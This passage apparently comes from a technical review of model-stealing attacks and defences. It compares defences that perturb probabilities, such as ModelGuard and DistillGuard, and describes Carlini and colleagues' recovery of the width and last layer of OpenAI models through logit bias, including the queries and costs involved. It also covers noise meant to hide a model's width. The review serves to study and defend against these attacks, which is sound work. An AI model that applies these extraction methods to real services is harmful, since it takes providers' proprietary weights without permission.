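For example, suppose the thief learns from a returned value only that the true value lies in an interval of width w, with every point equally likely. Then H = ln w, and the bound is about w²/17. The thief's best guess is the midpoint, which has an average squared error of w²/12, so the bound is fairly tight in this case.

This bound limits how well a thief can reconstruct probabilities, but it limits the copy's accuracy less, because the labels remain correct.

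The main version of the defence, ModelGuard-S, works like rounding with a grid that grows as queries arrive. For each class, the provider keeps an ordered list of answers it has already returned. When the model computes a new answer, the provider returns the first answer on the list within ε of it. If there is none, the provider returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the end of the list.

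Suppose the first cat photograph gets 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The list is empty, so the first customer receives these exact values. The next photograph gets 0.95 and 0.05. The two answers differ by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the second customer also receives 0.70 and 0.30, and can't tell the photographs apart.

Returning the first suitable entry in the list, instead of the closest, ensures that a repeated query gets the same error. Tang and colleagues tried a version that returned the closest entry. The list had grown by the time the attacker sent the same 50,000 photographs again, so some answers changed. On one dataset, 2,335 did, and averaging the two answers to each of those queries reduced the average distance from the truth from 0.300 to 0.193.

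### How the adaptive attacks fared

Tang and colleagues tested the defences on four image classifiers. The strongest copies learned from 50,000 real photographs and had the same architecture as the original. Some attackers trained their copies directly on the perturbed answers, some used only the labels, and others first tried to reconstruct the true probabilities.

One reconstruction method, D-DAE, trains a separate network to turn perturbed answers back into clean ones. Another, the Partial Bayes attack, runs the known defence on many candidate answers, keeps the candidates that would have produced the answer received, and averages them. For instance, if the provider rounds to one decimal place and returns 0.3, the attack keeps the candidates between 0.25 and 0.35.

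The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best copy that any attack produced.

| Dataset | Original | No defence | Rounded to one decimal | Labels only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 classes) | 85.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 82.2 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |

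Rounding to one decimal lowered the best copy's score by 0.5 to 5 points. By contrast, a rounding step of 0.008 defeated the wide-step attack by Noman and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, although those networks' raw outputs aren't directly comparable with probabilities.

ModelGuard-S reduced the copy's accuracy by about 16 percentage points on the 200-class bird species task and by less than 3 on the ten-class task. The copy's agreement with the original fell from 79.7% to 59.3% on birds and from 89.7% to 87.1% on the ten-class task. A single label omits much more of the information in the probabilities when there are 200 classes than when there are ten.

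ModelGuard-S can't protect better than returning only labels, although it appears to do slightly better in three rows. It leaves the labels unchanged, so an attacker can keep only the labels and use whichever attack worked best in the labels-only column. On Caltech256, the best copy against ModelGuard-S would then reach at least 75.8%, not 75.2%.

Its advantage over returning only labels is that customers keep some information about confidence. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could still use that information to recognise images unlike anything in the training data. They measured the probability that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. This probability stayed at 0.8 or above for ε up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 until ε reached 1.5. With labels alone it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

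The other defences worked much better against naive attackers than against adaptive ones. ModelGuard-W, a variant that assumes the attacker will train directly on the answers, reduced the score of such an attacker's copy on Caltech256 to 56.0%. An attacker who kept only the labels reached 72.5%, and the Partial Bayes attack reached 80.8%, close to the 83.0% reached without any defence.

The formula by Lee and colleagues also proved weaker than their own adaptive tests had suggested. At the strength Tang and colleagues used, a copy trained directly on the perturbed probabilities reached 76.9% on Caltech256, and one trained on D-DAE's reconstructions reached 80.8%. A copy trained on labels alone reached 72.5%, so the probabilities still helped even when perturbed.

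The Partial Bayes results call for more caution than those for D-DAE. Tang and colleagues couldn't try every candidate, so they drew them from near each true answer. A real thief doesn't know the true answer and would have to search more widely. The attack is therefore a demanding test of ModelGuard-S, but it probably exaggerates how easily a thief could defeat the other defences.

None of these experiments measured weights. Tang and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, a copy whose answers have a higher loss must also have different weights from the original. But they did not test any attack that tries to solve for the weights, such as one that looks for the exact inputs where the returned answer changes.

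### When repeating a query helps

Tang and colleagues left random noise out of their experiments because their attacker may send unlimited queries, and so can remove the noise by repeating every query and averaging the answers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *CREDIT* (February 2026). In their experiment, repeating queries made the copy much worse.

CREDIT adds Gaussian noise for a different purpose, which is to help a provider show that a suspicious model is a copy. The noise goes into the embedding, a list of numbers inside the network from which the final layers compute the answer. The provider later compares the suspect's embeddings with its own on a set of test inputs and estimates their mutual information. If the noise has standard deviation σ, this can't exceed

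n · Δ² / (2σ²)

where n is the number of inputs and Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The provider sets a threshold below this limit and treats any model above the threshold as a copy. In supplementary tests, the estimate was about 0.05 for an independently trained model and 2.29 for a copy. On CIFAR-10, the method separated copies from independent models perfectly for all four architectures. The noise cost the provider about one point of accuracy or less. But the comparison requires access to the suspect's embeddings, which a thief has no reason to offer.

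The noise did not prevent copying, which it isn't meant to do. Shen and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed number of queries and varied how often each input was repeated.

| Times each input is sent | Distinct inputs, as a share of all available | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 17.2% |

The attacker in this test responds to the noise by averaging, but the thief who ignores the noise does best.

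A simple calculation explains why repetition doesn't pay on a fixed budget. Suppose the thief sends n different inputs m times each, for a total of Q = m·n queries. Averaging the repetitions reduces the noise variance in each answer from σ² to σ²/m. Fitting a linear model to n such answers reduces the effect on its parameters by a further factor of about n, which gives

σ² / (m·n) = σ² / Q

The number of repetitions cancels out because training already averages over everything the thief has bought. Repeating inputs therefore doesn't reduce the noise any further, and it leaves fewer different examples to learn from. A deep network may partly memorise noisy answers instead of averaging them, so it could benefit a little from repetition, but evidently not enough to make up for having 90% fewer inputs.

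Repeating inputs does help a thief who can make more queries but has no more suitable inputs, as may happen with medical scans. It also helps in weight recovery, which needs accurate answers at particular points. Tang and colleagues are right that averaging removes fresh noise when queries are unlimited, though any shift in the average itself remains. But when the number of queries is fixed and the goal is an accurate copy, repetition is a poor use of them, as Shen and colleagues correctly argue.

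Shen and colleagues didn't train any copies on noise-free answers in this test, so the table can't show how much the noise hurt the copy. A copy trained on exact answers to 1% of the inputs might have been almost as bad. The experiment is evidence for the value of varied inputs, but only weak evidence that the noise is hard to average out.

### Corrupted answers from a language model

When a language model returns only text, the provider has no probabilities to round but can still rewrite the text or make some of it wrong. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) tested both methods with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-14B, and a 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematical problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests.

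Rewriting the answers in different words had no consistent effect on the student. With the strongest rewriting, the student solved 69.4% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 67.8% with the original answers. The rewriting harmed honest customers more, because it sometimes broke code, and the service's own score on a programming test fell by about 12%.

Jiang corrupted answers by asking the teacher to solve a problem but reach a wrong result, so that the errors would look plausible. These wrong answers replaced the correct ones for 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts, chosen at random. The last column of the table shows what honest customers would get, calculated from Jiang's figures for the loss in quality.

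| Answers corrupted | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Service itself, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |

At 30%, the student is better at mathematics than the corrupted service it learned from. A customer receives each wrong answer in full, while the student learns from thousands of answers, most of them correct. The student's mathematics scores differ too little to mean much, since each has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 problems. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the apparent improvement at 30% is four more solved problems.

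The student got steadily worse only in conversation, and most of that decline had already occurred at 5%. Another Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model graded the conversations, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defences, sent every prompt once and trained on every answer. An adaptive attacker could run the code against tests, check the mathematical answers with a solver and discard the failures. Jiang measured the student's ability, not its agreement with the teacher or the similarity of their weights. The main results also omit the student's scores before training on the teacher's answers. If the student could already solve about two thirds of the mathematical problems, the small effect of the corruption shows mainly that a competent model can tolerate some bad training data, and is little evidence of how well the defence prevents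 copying.

Withholding the reasoning behind answers had a far larger effect than making answers wrong. When the service returned only final answers, the student's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, but its programming score didn't fall. The service's own mathematics score dropped from 78.4% to 12.6%.

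## Evidence from commercial language model interfaces

The weight-recovery experiments described so far used small networks that the researchers trained themselves. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues attacked models that OpenAI was selling to the public. OpenAI gave permission and checked the results. Their attack starts from the output end of the model and relies on the shape of the last layer. It doesn't need nearly identical inputs, which tokens can't provide.

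### How logits reveal a model's width

A small example shows why the singular values of a table of logits reveal the model's hidden width, h. Suppose the hidden vector is (g₁, g₂), so h = 2, and the logits of four tokens are g₁, g₂, g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| C | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 1 |

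The logits for prompt C are three times those for A plus twice those for B. The logits for any further prompt also combine those for A and B, with different multiples, so the table has only two nonzero singular values no matter how many rows it has.

In a real model, inexact arithmetic makes the remaining singular values tiny instead of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for a sharp drop, where one singular value is many times larger than the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, no such drop appeared until the table had more than 2,048 prompts, because each prompt before that added a new direction. The estimate differed from the true width by at most one for five of the six open models they tested, the largest of which has a width of 8,192.

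GPT-2 Small was the exception, with the estimate of 757 described earlier. When the team ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 dimensions appeared, but the last dozen or so had very small singular values, which the model's usual low-precision arithmetic had hidden. This fits the earlier calculation that noise hides the weakest directions first.

### What the attack recovered

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, so the team reconstructed each full list of logits by combining the answers to many queries with different logit biases. The table shows the results for five commercial models. The error is the typical difference between an entry of the recovered matrix and the corresponding entry of the real matrix, after the change of basis that best aligns the two.

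| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | correct, but withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | correct, but withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

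A random matrix differs from the open models' real last layer by about 0.02, which is 30 to 40 times the errors for ada and babbage. The method had errors of 0.0004 and 0.0006 on two GPT-2 models, where the team could read every logit directly. Ada and babbage have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, so the similar errors suggest that the commercial interface added little error.

The recovered tables were clean enough to reveal a difference of one dimension. Some models use LayerNorm, which shifts the entries of the hidden vector so that they average zero, while others use RMSNorm, which doesn't. With LayerNorm, subtracting the average row from the table lowers the number of large singular values by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop for both ada and babbage.

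OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their queries cost less than $1,000.

The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers below are nonlinear. They also know of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered.

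### Precise logits from imprecise answers

The team compared several ways of reconstructing logits under different interface restrictions. They measured precision in bits. Each additional bit halves the error, so 18 bits correspond to an error of about 2⁻¹⁸.

| What the API returns | Bits of precision | Approximate error | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, stable method | 23.0 | 0.0000001 | 0.25 |
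| Top five log-probabilities, unstable method | 11.5 | 0.0003 | 0.64 |
| Top log-probability | 6.1 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| Top token only, simple search | 7.2 | 0.007 | 10.0 |
| Top token only, best search | 18.0 | 0.000004 | 3.7 |

Of the two methods that use five log-probabilities, the unstable one is better in theory because it extracts five logits from each query instead of four, but its equations are ill-conditioned because they subtract a number close to 1 from 1. For example, 1 − 0.9999 is 0.0001, so an error of 0.00005 in the second number changes the result by half. The attacker has to repeat some queries and still gets less precise logits.

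In the attack in the last row, the API returns only the most likely token and no numbers, yet the attacker recovers each logit to within a few millionths. The attacker gets this precision by varying the logit bias in tiny steps. Rounding the log-probabilities would therefore have achieved little as long as customers could still set a precise bias.

Carlini and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of queries such a search needs. OpenAI let customers bias up to 300 tokens at a time, and an answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, recovering them to 18 bits takes at least about 3 queries per logit, so the best search is close to the limit. Halving the error again adds only about 0.12 queries per logit to this minimum.

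This analysis assumes that a repeated query always gets the same answer. If the served logits varied by 0.01 between runs, the search would stall at about that precision, and a more precise result would require averaging over repeated queries.

### Quantization and noise in the 2024 study

Quantizing the weights did not stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and recovered the same width each time, using the same number of queries. Quantization changes the entries of the last layer, but the layer still has h columns, so the table of logits has the same rank.

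They also added noise to the logits they had already collected from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracted the last layer again. The noise was designed to be the same whenever a prompt was repeated. They measured the resulting error in the weights but not the harm to customers, and they don't name an amount of noise that would stop the attack without harming customers too much.

### What the providers changed

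Before publishing, the team informed every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI's fix, which didn't involve noise, stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities that the API returns, so customers could no longer combine the two features to read the logits of chosen tokens.

This made the attack more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can still search using only the logit bias and the returned token. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper when both features can be used together. At ten times the price, recovering the last layer would cost about $120 for babbage and about $20,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

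A provider could go further and replace the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Customers could still block unwanted words, but attackers would lose the finely adjustable number their search depends on. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is harder, because the attack needs at least h logits for each prompt and a limit just below this number would reveal h.

### Noise designed to hide the width

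Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested whether noise could protect an interface that reveals every logit. Their method adapts text watermarking, in which a provider uses a secret key to slightly raise the logits of some tokens. Anyone with the key can then recognise the text because those tokens appear unusually often. Boyle and colleagues make similar changes to raise the rank of the logit table, so that counting singular values no longer gives the model's width.

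The noise has to differ from prompt to prompt, because adding the same list of numbers to every row of the output matrix raises its rank by at most one. It also has to be the same whenever a prompt is repeated, so that averaging can't remove it. The defence therefore generates the noise with a pseudorandom function of the model's last hidden vector and a secret key.

In one failed version, Boyle and colleagues kept the tokens in their original order by sorting the random noise so that the token with the highest logit got the largest value, and so on down the list. An attacker could recover the width of Mistral-7B from the sorted noise alone. An interface that returned only a complete ranking of the tokens could therefore leak the width too.

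The main experiments used 10,000 prompts on Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096. When the defence added 0.1 to a random half of the logits, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend there, and adding 1 or more hid the width completely.

Noise of this size made the model worse, so Boyle and colleagues also tried transforming the logits before adding it. They multiplied the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, then applied the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵗ). Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but squeezes negative ones towards zero. For example, 8 stays at about 8, while −4 becomes 0.018 and −6 becomes 0.0025. The leading tokens stay far ahead of the rest, so the noise rarely changes which one ranks first.

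The table compares some of the settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under a larger model, so lower is better.

| Defence on Mistral-7B | MMLU score | Perplexity | Shared top-50 tokens | Width hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 100% | No |
| Add 2 to half the logits | 49.3% | 4.49 | 66% | Yes |
| Add 1 to a quarter | 54.6% | 3.73 | 81% | Yes |
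| Gaussian noise on a quarter | 55.3% | 3.58 | 85% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 3.26 | 100% | No |
| Softplus, then add 1 to a quarter | 56.7% | 3.35 | 92% | No |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | 94% | Yes |

On GPT-2, where they tested only additive noise, perplexity rose from 19.3 to between 20.6 and 66.7, depending on the setting.

The last setting in the table changes the model's probabilities much more than its loss of 1.2 percentage points on the exam suggests. The exam score depends mainly on which answer ranks first, and the perplexity test generated text at a temperature of 0.1, which almost always selects the most likely token, so both measures understate the change. The total variation distance between the original and altered probabilities averaged 0.50, compared with 0.14 for Gaussian noise without softplus. A customer who samples at an ordinary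 temperature, or uses the probabilities to judge the model's confidence, would therefore get very different results.

### Attackers who know the defence

Boyle and colleagues tested attacks tailored to their defence. Without noise, an attacker who knows about the softplus step can undo it and recover the width. When the noise was a constant, such as +1 on some tokens, they could partly correct for it and estimated the width at about 3,600. None of their attacks worked when Gaussian noise was added after softplus. Undoing softplus greatly magnifies errors in the values it compressed, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 is far larger than the difference between 0.018 and 0.0025. They leave other attacks on this version to future work.

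The averaging test is weaker evidence. It took 50 tables, each built from a different set of 10,000 prompts, and averaged them entry by entry. The width stayed hidden for the setting that adds 2 to half the logits. But averaging the answers to unrelated prompts shrinks the differences between prompts by about as much as it shrinks the noise, so the attacker gains almost nothing.

Stacking the same 500,000 answers into one tall table would use them better. If the new prompts are as varied as the old ones, the true singular values grow about sevenfold, while the norm of the noise grows only about threefold. An attacker would surely try this, though it might still not reveal the width.

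Averaging worked when each repetition of a prompt got fresh noise. The model's width became visible after about 40 repetitions, which reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.16. The defence therefore depends on a repeated prompt getting the same noise each time, which is harder to guarantee on a commercial server than in an experiment.

### What the main interfaces return now

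The full logits that this defence protects are no longer easy to get. In the OpenRouter survey by Chauvin and colleagues, Azure and Fireworks AI returned only five log-probabilities per token, xAI returned eight, and the others returned twenty. The endpoints that returned log-probabilities served all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series. Many others served models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so the log-probabilities put no secret at risk.

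OpenAI's newer models are more restrictive. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities only when the customer set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-5.6 has the same setting, so it may return them too.

In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities. This is only one person's test, but if it is right, the interface still allowed the logit bias that the token-only search needs.

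Some models also restrict the temperature setting. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial summary checked in March 2026, lists the setting as unsupported for the reasoning models o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Users therefore can't raise the temperature of these models to estimate logits from sampled text.

Smaller changes can also make an attack more expensive. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for a single token. They don't report how many decimal places the log-probabilities had, but the last digits are of little use if they change with every request.

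### How much the served logits vary

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. To compare this variation with the noise that parameter recovery can tolerate, we need to know its size in logits.

The measurements by Fu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the logits vary. The most variable 1% or so of their probabilities moved by as much as 0.05. Even for a probability near 0.5, the gap between the token's logit and the competing ones must change by 0.2 to produce such a move. If the variation is roughly normal, a range of 0.2 over 50 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04. This estimate is based on the most variable probabilities, so typical logits may vary less.

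The number format makes an error of this size plausible. The models ran in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the last layer's output is stored in this format, rounding a logit near 20 up instead of down changes it by 0.125.

We can compare the estimate with the noise levels in the Mistral-7B experiment. Adding a number to a random half of the logits produces noise with a standard deviation of half that number.

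| Source of the noise | Standard deviation | Effect on finding the width |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable served logits (estimate) | about 0.04 | not tested directly |
| 0.1 added to half the logits | 0.05 | clearly visible |
| 0.5 added to half the logits | 0.25 | partly visible |
| 1 added to half the logits | 0.5 | hidden |

Ordinary variation therefore appears too small to hide the width of a model like Mistral-7B. It is also mostly independent between repeats, so averaging 25 repeats of each prompt would reduce it to about 0.008. Larger deployments may be noisier than the single processors and batches of at most 16 prompts that Fu and colleagues used. Model size seems to matter little, since they found similar variation in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

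The attack on ada and babbage is more direct evidence. It succeeded on OpenAI's own servers, with whatever variation they had at the time.

Changes to the model may also hinder an attacker, because answers from two versions don't belong in the same table. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. Across all providers, they found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an attacker who finishes within a few weeks would usually face a single version, although they may have missed small changes because they deliberately set a high detection threshold.

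However, this small variation could break the defence by Boyle and colleagues. Their pseudorandom function takes the hidden vector as its input and gives an unrelated output if even the last digit changes. A server that computes slightly different hidden vectors for the same prompt would therefore add new noise each time, and the attacker could average it away. Boyle and colleagues mention that the provider could keep the noise the same by using the text of the prompt as the input instead.

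### Copying from text

Removing log-probabilities or perturbing logits doesn't stop someone from training a new model on the text a service sells. Boyle and colleagues cite, as an example, a Reuters report from January 2025 that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had improperly obtained OpenAI data. The concern was that someone might have used the output of OpenAI's API to build a competing product. An investigation doesn't establish that this happened, or how much any copied model gained from it.

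A copier of this kind needs good answers but not exact logits, and the softplus defence is designed to keep the answers good. In Jiang's experiments, a student model's mathematics and programming scores barely fell even when 30% of the answers it learned from were wrong, so the small loss of quality from softplus would probably make little difference to the copier.

Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting weights threatens providers more than training a copy on the model's text output. Their attack recovered a layer that can't answer prompts by itself, whereas a copy trained on text can compete with the original immediately.
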